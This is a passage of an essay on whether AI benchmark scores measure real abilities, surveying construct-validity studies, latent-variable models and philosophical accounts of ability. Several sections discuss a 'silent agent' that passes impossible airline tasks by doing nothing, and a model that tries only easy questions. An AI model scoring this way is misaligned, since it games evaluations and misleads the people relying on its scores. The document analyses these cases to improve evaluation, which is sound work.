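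A network based on human abilities may not fit language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to fit abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to benchmark results for 591 models but could not get an acceptable fit. The benchmarks may have been poor tests of those abilities, or models' abilities may be organised differently from people's. Freiesleben accepts that there is no straightforward way to decide, and would usually doubt the benchmarks first because machine-learning researchers have little practice in validating them. That is sensible for now, but as a permanent rule it would let researchers keep replacing benchmarks until the results fit the human network.

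Five months earlier, Freiesleben had helped to make the case for Kane's approach. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the basic idea as

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measurement, *A* the assumptions and *I* the intended conclusion. Researchers state *I*, work out which *A* would make it follow, look for evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow *I* to what the evidence supports.

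Freiesleben and Zezulka examine whether a model's error rate on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition, reflects its error rate on image classification in general. When researchers collected a new set of photographs by the same method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Scores also fell on other image collections, while rankings largely held. The labels are also in doubt, because each photograph has only one, though about 20% could reasonably have several. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but only weakly supports claims about how often they would be wrong elsewhere.

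The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For abilities like reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory that explains the construct and its relations to others, and they regard the two accounts as complementary. The papers differ mainly on where to start, and the right starting point probably depends on the ability. People can watch software engineering being done, so a company can test a stated claim about it without a theory of how all abilities fit together. Nobody can check a "reasoning" score against a job in the same way, so Freiesleben's demand for a definition is much harder to avoid.

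### How often benchmark papers give such evidence

All three accounts require researchers to say what they are trying to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often researchers do this. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then picked out and assessed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

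Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability or other phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a summary of the review, says that roughly half of the benchmarks lacked a clear, uncontested definition, but these percentages imply about 59%. A contested definition is still much better than none, because readers can see which meaning the authors chose.

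Researchers often chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model performs with larger numbers.

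Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers. This includes papers whose only evidence was an argument that their tasks were realistic, so the share with strong evidence must be lower. The percentages are approximate because agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect, for the 46 papers that got a second review.

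Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Among other things, they ask developers to define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, measure the phenomenon's components separately, and choose tasks that represent the whole range. Developers who reuse an older dataset should report how results on the new version differ. Developers should also test separately for skills that the benchmark is not meant to measure. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model that understands the question may still get the format wrong. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean reports that one academic reviewer described the recommendations as in some sense "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

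### Inferring abilities from many scores

If an ability exists, or at least if it is useful to speak of one, it should leave a pattern across many tests. Latent-variable models look for such patterns. The simplest kind assumes that for each AI system

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is the list of its scores, *f* its unobserved abilities, and *L* a table of how strongly each score depends on each ability. The last term, *e*, covers whatever is peculiar to a single test, including chance.

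Suppose many systems take three mathematics tests and three history tests. If the mathematics scores rise and fall together, and so do the history scores, but the two groups are unrelated, the statistical model needs two abilities to explain the pattern. If all six scores rise and fall together, one ability is enough, and the data give no reason to infer a separate mathematical ability.

Leaving aside the objection that an ability is a disposition and not a hidden quantity, researchers still have to choose among several kinds of model. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that this choice commits them to a theory of what a capability is. They describe five theories from human testing:

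- Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error.
- Item response theory estimates a hidden level of ability from which questions a system gets right, taking account of their difficulty.
- Cognitive diagnostic models list the separate skills that a system has mastered.
- Bayesian network models add that some skills depend on others.
- Response-time models also use speed, which for an AI model may reflect the hardware more than the ability.

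A cognitive diagnostic model also gives each question a slip probability and a guess probability, which correspond to 1 − *a* and *b* in the score equation.

Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, rephrasing the questions in several ways, and analysed the same answers under four of the theories. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about spotting sarcasm, but item response theory produced a lower estimate of its ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two methods that model separate skills produced different estimates of social reasoning. In the cognitive diagnostic model, poor social reasoning was the only possible cause of poor film recommendations. The Bayesian network included poor world knowledge as another possible cause, so its estimates of social reasoning were much higher. The answers are compatible with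 both explanations, so the choice of skills has to be justified on other grounds.

Jo and Wilson also warn that all these theories treat errors as random. AI models, however, make systematic errors that depend on the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding conversation. They therefore ask evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which conditions the evaluators varied, and whether the results hold under another theory.

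Kearns fitted latent-variable models to a much larger set of results, from 4,395 AI models on 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. AI models with more parameters do better on most tasks, so what looks like an ability in an ordinary latent-variable model may just be size. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", each ability depends partly on the number of parameters. The model also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing.

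In the ordinary model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and an intuition for meaning, and the third as keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the ordinary model's dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change. Including size did improve the balance between fit and complexity.

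Kearns also predicted the best models' scores on each task from the abilities estimated on the other 18. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for size alone. Both methods predicted scores better than size alone on every task, which suggests that the estimated abilities help predict scores on new tasks of the same general kind. The structured model's advantage over the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

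### Whether these models can detect a shared fault

A latent-variable model can separate out a fault in one benchmark, because the fault ends up in *e*, but a fault that all the benchmarks share is much harder to separate out.

Suppose that on every benchmark, systems pass 38% of the tasks they cannot do, as the silent agent does on τ-bench's airline tasks. This equal error rate would shrink the gaps between systems but keep their order. Apart from random variation, it would also leave the correlations between benchmarks unchanged, because each score would still be a linear function of the share of tasks a system can do. A model based on correlations would therefore describe the abilities the same way with or without these errors. A model that includes a guess probability could in principle estimate the 38%, but only if the data included systems weak enough to show where the scores level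 off. Kearns fixed this level in advance from the number of answer options.

The fault may also vary between systems. For example, some may be better than others at eliminating wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Suppose reasoning explains 36% of the variance in every test, this unrelated exam skill explains another 36%, and the remaining 28% is specific to each test. Any two tests then correlate at 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. They would also correlate at 0.72 if reasoning explained 72% of the variance and exam skill explained none. Fitting a latent-variable model gives the same single factor in both cases, and testing more systems would not help to tell them apart. An evaluator who calls that factor "reasoning" would be half wrong in the first case, because exam skill accounts for half of the variance the factor explains.

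The 19 tasks in Kearns's data had an average correlation of 0.64, or 0.48 after an adjustment for model size. Because all the tasks are multiple-choice, the remaining correlation could come from general ability, from the shared format, or from both. Jo and Wilson acknowledge the same problem in their own models. They have to assume that the effects of wording average out to zero, because otherwise nobody could separate those effects from ability.

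Researchers can detect a fault that tests share by measuring the same ability in different ways, as Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. In the example, they could add tests in which the systems write their own answers. Suppose exam skill explained half of the common factor in the old tests, so that reasoning explained only 36% of their variance, and reasoning also explained 36% of the variance in the new tests. The old and new tests would then correlate at only 0.36. If reasoning explained 72% of the variance in both kinds of test, the correlation would stay at 0.72.

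Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 existing benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then compared how the models ranked. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Some benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

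The capability benchmarks may still be sound. Models may gain knowledge and reasoning together as developers make them larger and train them better, in which case even two excellent tests would correlate strongly. But these results give developers little basis for treating separate "knowledge" and "reasoning" scores as measures of two abilities. Desai and colleagues also chose the group labels themselves, and they note that benchmarks in one group may define the same concept in different but reasonable ways.

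Varying the format doesn't expose a fault that affects every format. If developers have trained their models on published questions of all kinds, scores on multiple-choice and written tests may rise together, and the correlations will look like evidence of a general ability. Detecting this problem requires evidence beyond those scores, such as results on new questions that no model could have seen in training.

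## Philosophical accounts of what it is to have an ability

Judging whether a score measures an ability requires some idea of what having an ability involves. Philosophers disagree about this, and much of the argument goes back to two examples that Anthony Kenny gave in the mid-1970s. In one, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life. Kenny denies that he has the ability to hit it, because he succeeded by luck and couldn't do it again. In the other, someone faces a pack of cards spread face down. She can pick a card that is red or black, since every card is one or the other, but she can't pick a red card on request, or a black one.

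### Ability as possible success

Kenny's target was the view that having an ability means that success is possible. Its defenders don't mean bare logical possibility. They hold certain facts fixed, such as a person's training and build, and ask whether there is at least one possible situation with those facts in which the person succeeds. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, calls this view possibilism and explains why Kenny's examples threaten it. Possibility obeys two basic rules, in which ◊ stands for "it is possible that":

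*p* → ◊*p*

◊(*p* or *q*) → (◊*p* or ◊*q*)

The top rule means that whatever actually happens is possible. The bottom one, the either-or rule, holds because if *p* or *q* happens in a situation, then *p* happens in it or *q* does. Both rules fail if ◊ means "this person can bring it about that". The darts player is a counterexample to the top rule, because he hit the bull without having the ability to hit it. The woman with the cards is a counterexample to the either-or rule. Darts can provide an even clearer one, because someone who can hit the board can hit one square millimetre of it or another, but she probably can't hit any particular square millimetre that you name.

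Possibilism also has trouble with degrees of ability. Suppose one weather forecaster's method is right 99% of the time and another's is right 55%. It is possible for either forecaster to get tomorrow's weather right, so possibilism gives no reason to call one better than the other.

Not everyone accepts Kenny's verdict on the darts player. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) points out that this argument seems compelling after a fluke: "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to hit it on that throw." "Able" may have two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional abilities. People have the simple ability to do anything they actually do, but an intentional ability requires some control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die has the simple ability to roll it but not the intentional one.

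*Ability and Possibility* uses a similar ambiguity in "can" to defend the possibility view. An accidental success is enough on the weaker reading, but on the stronger reading the context also restricts what counts as doing the thing, so a lucky hit may not count. The darts player then lacks the stronger ability if all his hits in the relevant situations are accidents. This defense may well succeed, but a defender of the view still has to explain what makes a hit an accident.

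### What would happen if one tried

An older idea, going back to David Hume in 1748 and G. E. Moore in 1912, is that people can do what they would do if they chose to. On the conditional analysis, the usual modern form of this idea, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. On a standard theory of such conditionals, she would do it if she tried just in case she does it in the possible situation most like the actual one in which she tries.

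The conditional analysis improves on possibilism in the card case, because there seems to be no definite answer to whether the woman would pick a red card if she tried. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) discusses a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard and announces that she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. We don't want to agree, but we don't quite want to say that she can't. The conditional analysis explains our hesitation, because it is just as unsettled whether she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

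The conditional analysis also doesn't imply the either-or rule, because trying for a red card and trying for a black one are different attempts. The woman might draw black if she tried for red, and red if she tried for black. She would then be unable to draw either colour by trying for it, but would certainly succeed if she tried only to draw a card that was red or black.

The conditional analysis does less well when someone has made an attempt. No situation is more like the actual one than the actual one itself, so if the poor darts player tried and hit the bull, it is true that he would hit it if he tried. On this analysis, he therefore had the ability on that throw. Boylan's argument makes this easier to accept, but by the same reasoning, skilled people who fail lacked the ability when they tried. In J. L. Austin's example, a golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is then false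 that he would have holed it if he had tried, so on the conditional analysis he was unable to hole it. Yet he seems to have had the ability all along.

A common reply distinguishes general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve, because she has learned how and has often done it, but she lacks the specific ability, because she isn't in a position to serve now. A defender of the conditional analysis can say that the golfer has the general ability to hole such putts but lacked the specific ability to hole that one, and that the analysis concerns only specific abilities. Mandelkern and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. In their version, a skilled golfer has an easy shot onto the green, and they find it natural to say afterwards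 that he was able to make that shot at that time.

Keith Lehrer raised the opposite problem in 1968 with a man who would succeed if he chose to, but who can't choose to. The man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and is offered a bowl of them. Nothing is wrong with his hands, but he can't bring himself to choose to take one, so Lehrer concludes that he is unable to touch one. Similarly, a patient in a coma can't raise her arm, but the conditional is still true of her, because if she tried to raise it she would be awake and would succeed.

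If we add that the person must also be able to choose or try, the analysis explains one ability in terms of another, and we still need to say what the ability to choose consists in. Donald Davidson suggested replacing the choice with desires and beliefs that would give the person a reason to act. This doesn't solve the problem of Lehrer's man, because his aversion also stops him from having the desire. Another defence is that the analysis covers only physical abilities, not psychological ones. That may be true, but we ordinarily count both when we say what someone can do.

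People can also do some things only when they aren't trying to. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and disturb it.

### Finks, masks and the dispositional accounts

The conditional analysis may fail because of a more general problem with conditionals. Philosophers have found that this kind of definition also fails for dispositions such as fragility. An example is the natural definition that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if something hit it.

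C. B. Martin showed in 1994 that a test can remove the disposition it is supposed to reveal. He imagined a device that makes a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but current would not flow if you tested it. David Lewis described a sorcerer who would change a fragile glass the instant anything struck it, so that it would not break. Philosophers call such a disposition "finkish". Jaster notes that an ordinary fuse can do the same to a wire.

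A mask prevents the effect without removing the disposition. Mark Johnston's example from 1992 is a glass with packing material inside it. The glass is still fragile, but the packing would keep it from breaking if it were struck. When something fails a test because of a fink or a mask, the failure doesn't show that it lacked the disposition before the test.

The philosophers whom Randolph Clarke called the "new dispositionalists", including Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith, applied this lesson to abilities. According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), Fara and Vihvelin both explain abilities by dispositions to respond in a certain way to one's own trying. Fara (2008) holds that a person has the ability to do something in given circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances.

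On this account, a golfer whose putt is blown off course by a sudden gust keeps his ability, because the gust only masks it. The poor darts player doesn't gain an ability from one fluke, any more than a sturdy mug becomes fragile because it once broke in a freak accident. The woman with the cards has a disposition to draw a red or black card when she tries to draw one, but not to draw red when she tries for red, since she is just as likely to draw black.

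Vihvelin also separates narrow abilities from wide ones. A person's narrow abilities depend only on her internal make-up, so an exact duplicate of her under the same laws of nature would have the same ones. Her wide abilities also depend on her surroundings. The tennis player without a racket still has the narrow ability to serve but lacks the wide one.

Clarke doubts that having a disposition is enough for having an ability. Suppose a device in a woman's room would paralyse her arm the moment she tried to raise it. She doesn't know about the device and couldn't turn it off. Her arm is healthy, so a new dispositionalist can say she has the ability to raise it and the device is a fink. Clarke accepts that people in such cases may keep a general capacity, but he thinks that in an ordinary sense they may still be unable to act. He writes, "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity."

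The new dispositionalist can again reply that the woman has the general ability and lacks only the specific one. This is reasonable if the account was meant to explain general abilities. But several of these philosophers wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events determined what they did. For that purpose, the ability to act otherwise then and there seems to matter more.

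Lehrer's man also remains a problem. He seems to have the disposition to take a red sweet when he tries to, because the only thing he can't do is try. Fara argued that his account could deal with such cases, but Clarke doubted it. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) concludes that the new accounts share some of the conditional analysis's problems and have others of their own.

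### Success in enough situations

Jaster proposes to count successes across many possible situations. On her view, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. If *I* measures how many of the relevant situations are ones in which she intends to act, and *P* how many of those are ones in which she also succeeds, then her success rate is

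*v* = *P*/*I*

and she has the ability if *v* is high enough. This is different from her track record, the share of her actual attempts that succeeded. A track record is good evidence about *v*, but it can mislead. A person who has made one lucky throw has a perfect record and still misses in nearly all the other situations that count.

The account handles both of Kenny's examples. The darts player hits the bull in very few of the situations in which he intends to. The woman with the cards succeeds almost every time she intends to draw a red or black card, but only half the time when she intends to draw a red one. The either-or rule therefore fails on this account, as Kenny thought it should. His examples count only against analyses that require just one success, not, as he concluded, against every analysis in terms of possible situations.

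Which situations are relevant depends on which facts we hold fixed, and Jaster uses this to explain the difference between general and specific abilities. Suppose a gymnast has broken his arm. If we hold fixed only his training, balance and build, he does a handstand in most of the situations in which he intends to, so he has the general ability. If we also hold the broken arm fixed, he fails in nearly all of them, so he lacks the specific ability. There are many degrees between general and specific. The facts we hold fixed for a general ability are usually facts about the person's own body and mind, but Jaster argues that they only have to be stable. For example, the ability to recognise a certain building depends partly on what the building looks like.

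The account also gives the right result for Lehrer's man. If we hold his aversion fixed, there are no relevant situations in which he intends to take a red sweet, so *I* is zero, *P*/*I* is undefined, and he lacks the ability. If we instead consider situations without the aversion, he intends to take one in many of them and succeeds.

A success rate can also measure how good someone is, though reliability is only part of that. Jaster sketches a simple formula that combines reliability *R* with the average quality of the performances *A*, giving each a weight that depends on what we care about:

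success rate = *mR* + *nA*

A pianist who gets through a piece every time but plays it dully might have *R* = 1 and *A* = 0.4. Another who breaks down half the time but otherwise plays superbly would have *R* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.5, because a breakdown counts as zero. With equal weights of 1, the dull pianist scores higher, 1.4 to 1.0. If only quality matters, the other pianist scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4.

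It is harder to say what proportion of successes is high enough. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss the basketball player Stephen Curry, who can make difficult three-point shots although he may miss more of them than he makes. The woman trying to draw a red card succeeds half the time, perhaps more often than Curry, but she is only guessing, while he has an ability. Jaster lets the required proportion vary with context, so she can set it higher for the cards, but the proportion doesn't explain why we should.

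This is probably because anyone can draw a red card half the time, while hardly anyone could match Curry. Mandelkern and colleagues similarly suggest that a low success rate may be enough if the baseline for such shots is low. To tell skill from luck, we have to compare a person's success rate with that of people who lack the skill, which is the comparison of *a* with *b* in the score equation.

### Ability as having a suitable action available

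Mandelkern and colleagues keep the idea that ability depends on what would happen if one tried, but they allow the person to try something else. On their "act conditional analysis", a person can do something if there is some practically available action, not necessarily the same one, that would lead her to do it if she tried that action. A man who can't breathe normally on purpose would breathe normally if he tried to work on a paper. Jaster amends her own account in much the same way for a singer who sings in tune only when he isn't thinking about it. He has the ability if he sings in tune in a sufficient proportion of the situations in which he simply intends to sing, provided that singing in tune counts as a success.

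An action is practically available to a person, roughly, if they could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing the thing in question or of not doing it. Taking a red sweet isn't available to Lehrer's man, because his aversion means he couldn't reasonably decide on it. Suppose the golfer who missed had aimed to the left of a tree just before a freak gust, and aiming to the right would have worked. Then we can say he was able to make the shot, since all he had to do was aim to the right. A beginner who aimed to the right would probably still have missed.

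Whether a person can do something also depends on what she knows. Suppose a woman has one chance to press one of 100 buttons, and only the seventh wins a prize. She can press the seventh button, but if she doesn't know it wins, it seems wrong to say that she can win. A bystander who knows which button wins might still say, "She can win; she just has to press the seventh." Mandelkern and colleagues think both judgments are right because "can" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the person knows about her situation, and an objective reading, which depends on all the relevant facts.

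The claim that the woman in Kenny's card example can draw a red card has the same two readings. On the subjective reading, it isn't definitely true, because she doesn't know which cards are red. Someone who has seen the faces could truly say that she can, because she only has to take the third card from the left.

Mandelkern and colleagues accept the either-or rule for a single draw. If she can draw a red or black card, then either she can draw a red one or she can draw a black one, although there may be no fact about which. They reject the rule for general abilities, which they think require a suitable action to be available in a large enough share of normal situations. In most normal situations she can do something to get a red or black card, but it doesn't follow that she can get a red one in most of them, or a black one in most of them. This is a better reply to Kenny than it may seem,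 because he was asking about skill, which is general.

The weak point of the analysis is the notion of a practically available action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this notion already seems to contain the idea of ability, and that Mandelkern and colleagues don't explain what makes a sweet available to most people but not to Lehrer's man. They admit that their account may be circular and say they want to clarify what "can" means rather than define it in terms of something else. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) argues that the analysis doesn't escape Lehrer's objection.

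### When success is certain

A woman who draws a card from an ordinary pack can't fail to draw a red or black one. On every account, she has the ability to draw a red or black card, but this is just the ability to draw a card. She needs a working hand and a pack within reach, but she doesn't need to know anything about the colours.

The accounts disagree about more extreme cases. Suppose someone has swapped the pack for one with only red cards, without telling her. Or suppose the task is "draw a card or leave the pack alone", which she will do whatever happens, even if she is asleep. Kenny held that nobody has the ability to bring about something that is bound to be true. The table shows what each approach implies for these cases and for his original ones.

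| Account of ability | Hit the bull, after one fluke | Draw red from an ordinary pack | Draw red from an all-red pack | Draw a card or leave the pack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would succeed if one tried | Yes, on that throw | Unsettled | Yes | Yes |
| Disposition to succeed when trying | No | No | Yes, with that pack | Unclear |
| Success in enough situations | No | No, unless half is enough | Yes, if the pack stays fixed | Yes, if one can intend it |
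| A suitable action is available | On that throw, yes; in general, no | Unsettled, unless one knows the cards | Yes | Yes, but one can't avoid it |

Most of the disagreement about the all-red pack disappears once we separate specific from general abilities. With this pack, she is in a position to draw a red card. To test for a general ability, we would vary the packs, and she would then draw red no more often than chance. In Vihvelin's terms, her ability is at most a wide one, because an exact duplicate of her with an ordinary pack wouldn't have it.

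A task that nobody can fail, such as drawing a card or leaving the pack alone, is harder to classify. Possibilism and the conditional analysis both give the agent a trivial ability to do it. Fara's formula doesn't clearly settle the matter, because the outcome follows whether or not the agent tries, so it is odd to call it a response to her trying. On Jaster's account, the agent's success rate is 100% as long as there is a relevant situation in which she intends to draw a card or leave the pack alone. Jaster reports, without objecting, Kenny's verdict that there is no such ability. To reach that verdict on her own account, Jaster would have to say that nobody can intend to do such a thing, or that doing it doesn't count as a success. The second option seems more promising, because people can intend to do pointless things.

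Mandelkern and colleagues analyse "she cannot but do it" as meaning that she will do it whichever available action she tries. They use the example of a badly wired lift to show that the conditional analysis counts people as compelled when they aren't. The button for the ground floor takes a man to the basement, and the button for the basement takes him to the ground floor. If he tried to avoid the basement, he would end up there, and the same is true of the ground floor. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he can't avoid either floor, although he could reach only one of them. On their own account, he isn't compelled to go to either floor, because for each floor an available action would take him to the other.

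On the act conditional analysis, the woman can "draw a card or leave the pack alone", but she cannot avoid doing so. With the all-red pack, she can draw a red card, and she can also refrain by leaving the pack alone. One could follow Kenny and reserve the word "ability" for things that a person can both do and avoid doing. This fits Hume's description of liberty as "a power of acting or not acting" and Clarke's concern with what is up to a person. It would exclude the unavoidable task but still count drawing a red card from the all-red pack, since she controls whether she draws a card, though not its colour.

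If success is guaranteed regardless of skill, it is no evidence of skill, whether we call the ability trivial or say there is none. A cheat who can read secret marks on the backs of the cards will succeed every time when trying to draw red from an ordinary pack, while the woman will succeed half the time. One red card from that pack therefore doubles the odds that the person drawing is the cheat. A red card from the all-red pack leaves those odds unchanged, because either person would draw one.

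## Applying accounts of ability to AI models

Most philosophical accounts of ability depend on what happens when someone tries or intends to do something, and it isn't obvious what trying would be for a language model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that evaluators instead ask whether the best explanation of a model's output is that it was directed at the task. Evaluators can do this without deciding whether models have intentions.

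They start from a simpler view, which they think most people in machine learning hold. On this view, a model can do a task if it does it reliably in some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and harness. A model that fails with one prompt but succeeds with another can therefore still have the ability. However, a model also counts as having the ability if it succeeds for an unrelated reason.

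To illustrate the problem, Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he sorts every vase in the test correctly but may misjudge new ones.

Their conditional analysis adds a clause to exclude such cases. A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They describe such an output as the model "trying", for convenience only.

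### Testing whether an output is an attempt

To find out whether an output was directed at the task, evaluators change the input and run the model again. The output has to meet two conditions:

- It changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task.
- It stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't matter.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 to 24 + 34 and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to answer 57 to every question. The model gets 23 + 34 right, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, so its output doesn't meet the first condition.

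In another version, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60. The model will be right about once in 11 tries. When it is right, replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will usually change its answer, so the output doesn't meet the second condition.

Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer that a real model produces. If ability required only that success be possible, UNIFORM could do nearly everything a language model can do. Requiring reliability rules this out, and the test would discard UNIFORM's lucky answers.

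As stated, the two conditions are looser than the definition. A model that multiplies instead of adding will answer 782 to 23 + 34, but it meets both conditions for addition because its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Evaluators therefore need to check that the answer changes in the way the task requires. For example, adding and multiplying both give 4 for 2 + 2, but if the problem is changed to 2 + 3, a model that adds will answer 5 and one that multiplies will answer 6.

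The paper also acknowledges limits to the test. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so harmless changes are hard to find. A model's behaviour may also fit several explanations, in which case evaluators may have to study its internal workings.

The full protocol repeats the test over many questions and several sets of background conditions. The evaluator decides in advance what counts as an attempt, discards every output that doesn't qualify, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If the model succeeds reliably in at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

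Suppose a model answers 100 addition questions. On 60 of them, its answer depends on the numbers being added, and 54 of these answers are right. On the other 40, it outputs the same fixed number each time, which is right 4 times. Its ordinary score is 58%, but its success rate on the 60 attempts is 90%. The protocol can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, because it excludes failures that weren't attempts as well as lucky passes.

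### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Both of Kevin's ways of cheating have counterparts in real models. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three simple rules about the form of the sentences explained much of its success. One rule was to accept a conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, which might mean accepting "The dog chased the cat" as a consequence of "The cat chased the dog". BERT did worse when the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer.

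Swapping the dog and the cat is a relevant change that keeps the shared words the same, so it can show whether a model is using the shortcut or doing the task. However, an evaluator has to suspect the shortcut before looking for such a change. A test that replaced both animals in both sentences would not detect the shortcut.

Memorised answers raise the same difficulty. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect questions used to test causal reasoning. If a relevant detail in a question changes, a model that recalls the answer will tend to repeat it instead of working out the new one. But Harding and Sharadin accept that nobody knows how much rewording ensures that a question no longer resembles the memorised one.

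A person or model that relies on memory or a shortcut may still have an ability. If a rule gives the right answer for every Ming vase, Kevin can detect forgeries by using it. If he has only memorised some vases, an auction house that handles only those can still employ him. Harding and Sharadin would say that he has the ability in that setting but lacks the general one. By the same reasoning, a company whose customers ask only questions that a model has memorised can rely on the model's score, but can infer little from it about how the model would answer new questions.

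### The agent that does nothing

The silent agent that passes τ-bench tasks with impossible requests fails this test. If the evaluator makes a non-refundable ticket refundable and changes nothing else, the agent should cancel the ticket, but it still says nothing. The correct response depends on whether the ticket is refundable and the agent's behaviour doesn't, so the evaluator doesn't count the pass.

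An agent that applies the fare rule will change its decision, so it will still pass. Its decision should also stay the same if the evaluator changes only the passenger's name.

The earlier proposal to pair impossible requests with possible ones relies on the same change, but it counts the silent agent's pairs as failures. The protocol instead discards the agent's passes on the impossible requests and its failures on the possible ones, so no attempts remain.

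To run the test on conversations, evaluators would have to compare decisions instead of replies, because an agent seldom uses the same words twice and the simulated customer varies too. They would also need to run each version several times to tell a real response to the ticket from chance variation.

### A model that never tries

The definition has a gap when the record is empty. The analysis depends on a statement of the form "if the model tries, it succeeds", and on the simplest logical reading, this is true whenever the model doesn't try. The silent agent never tries, so it would have the ability to apply fare rules, along with every other ability.

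Harding and Sharadin reply that the evidence becomes more reliable as the model tries more of the questions. They advise caution about a model that tries only on a narrow range of them, and suggest examining its internal workings instead.

This is good advice about evidence, but it doesn't repair the definition. The silent agent plainly has no ability to apply fare rules, so the problem isn't a lack of evidence. Jaster's account avoids the problem because a success rate is undefined when the agent doesn't intend to act in any relevant situation. Harding and Sharadin could similarly require the model to attempt a large enough share of the questions in the same background conditions.

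That requirement would also deal with selective trying. A model might add single-digit numbers correctly and output 57 for everything else. In a test of 1,000 sums, 100 of them with single digits, it tries only those 100 and gets them all right. Its success rate on attempts is 100%, and it would still be 100% on a larger test of the same kind. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of questions a model tried and say how those questions differ from the rest.

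Models trained to refuse are a harder case. Harding and Sharadin imagine training that works so well that a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. They think we would want to say that the model has lost the ability, although it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The same problem arises with the man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet. They suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' idea of a practically available action, and measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as performing the action.

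With either amendment, a model that never tries under any conditions lacks the ability. But an evaluator has seen only some of the conditions, and a model that has refused 500 prompts might comply with the next one. A test without any attempts therefore doesn't show whether the model has the ability, and recording the result as a zero would be a mistake.

### Harnesses that do the work

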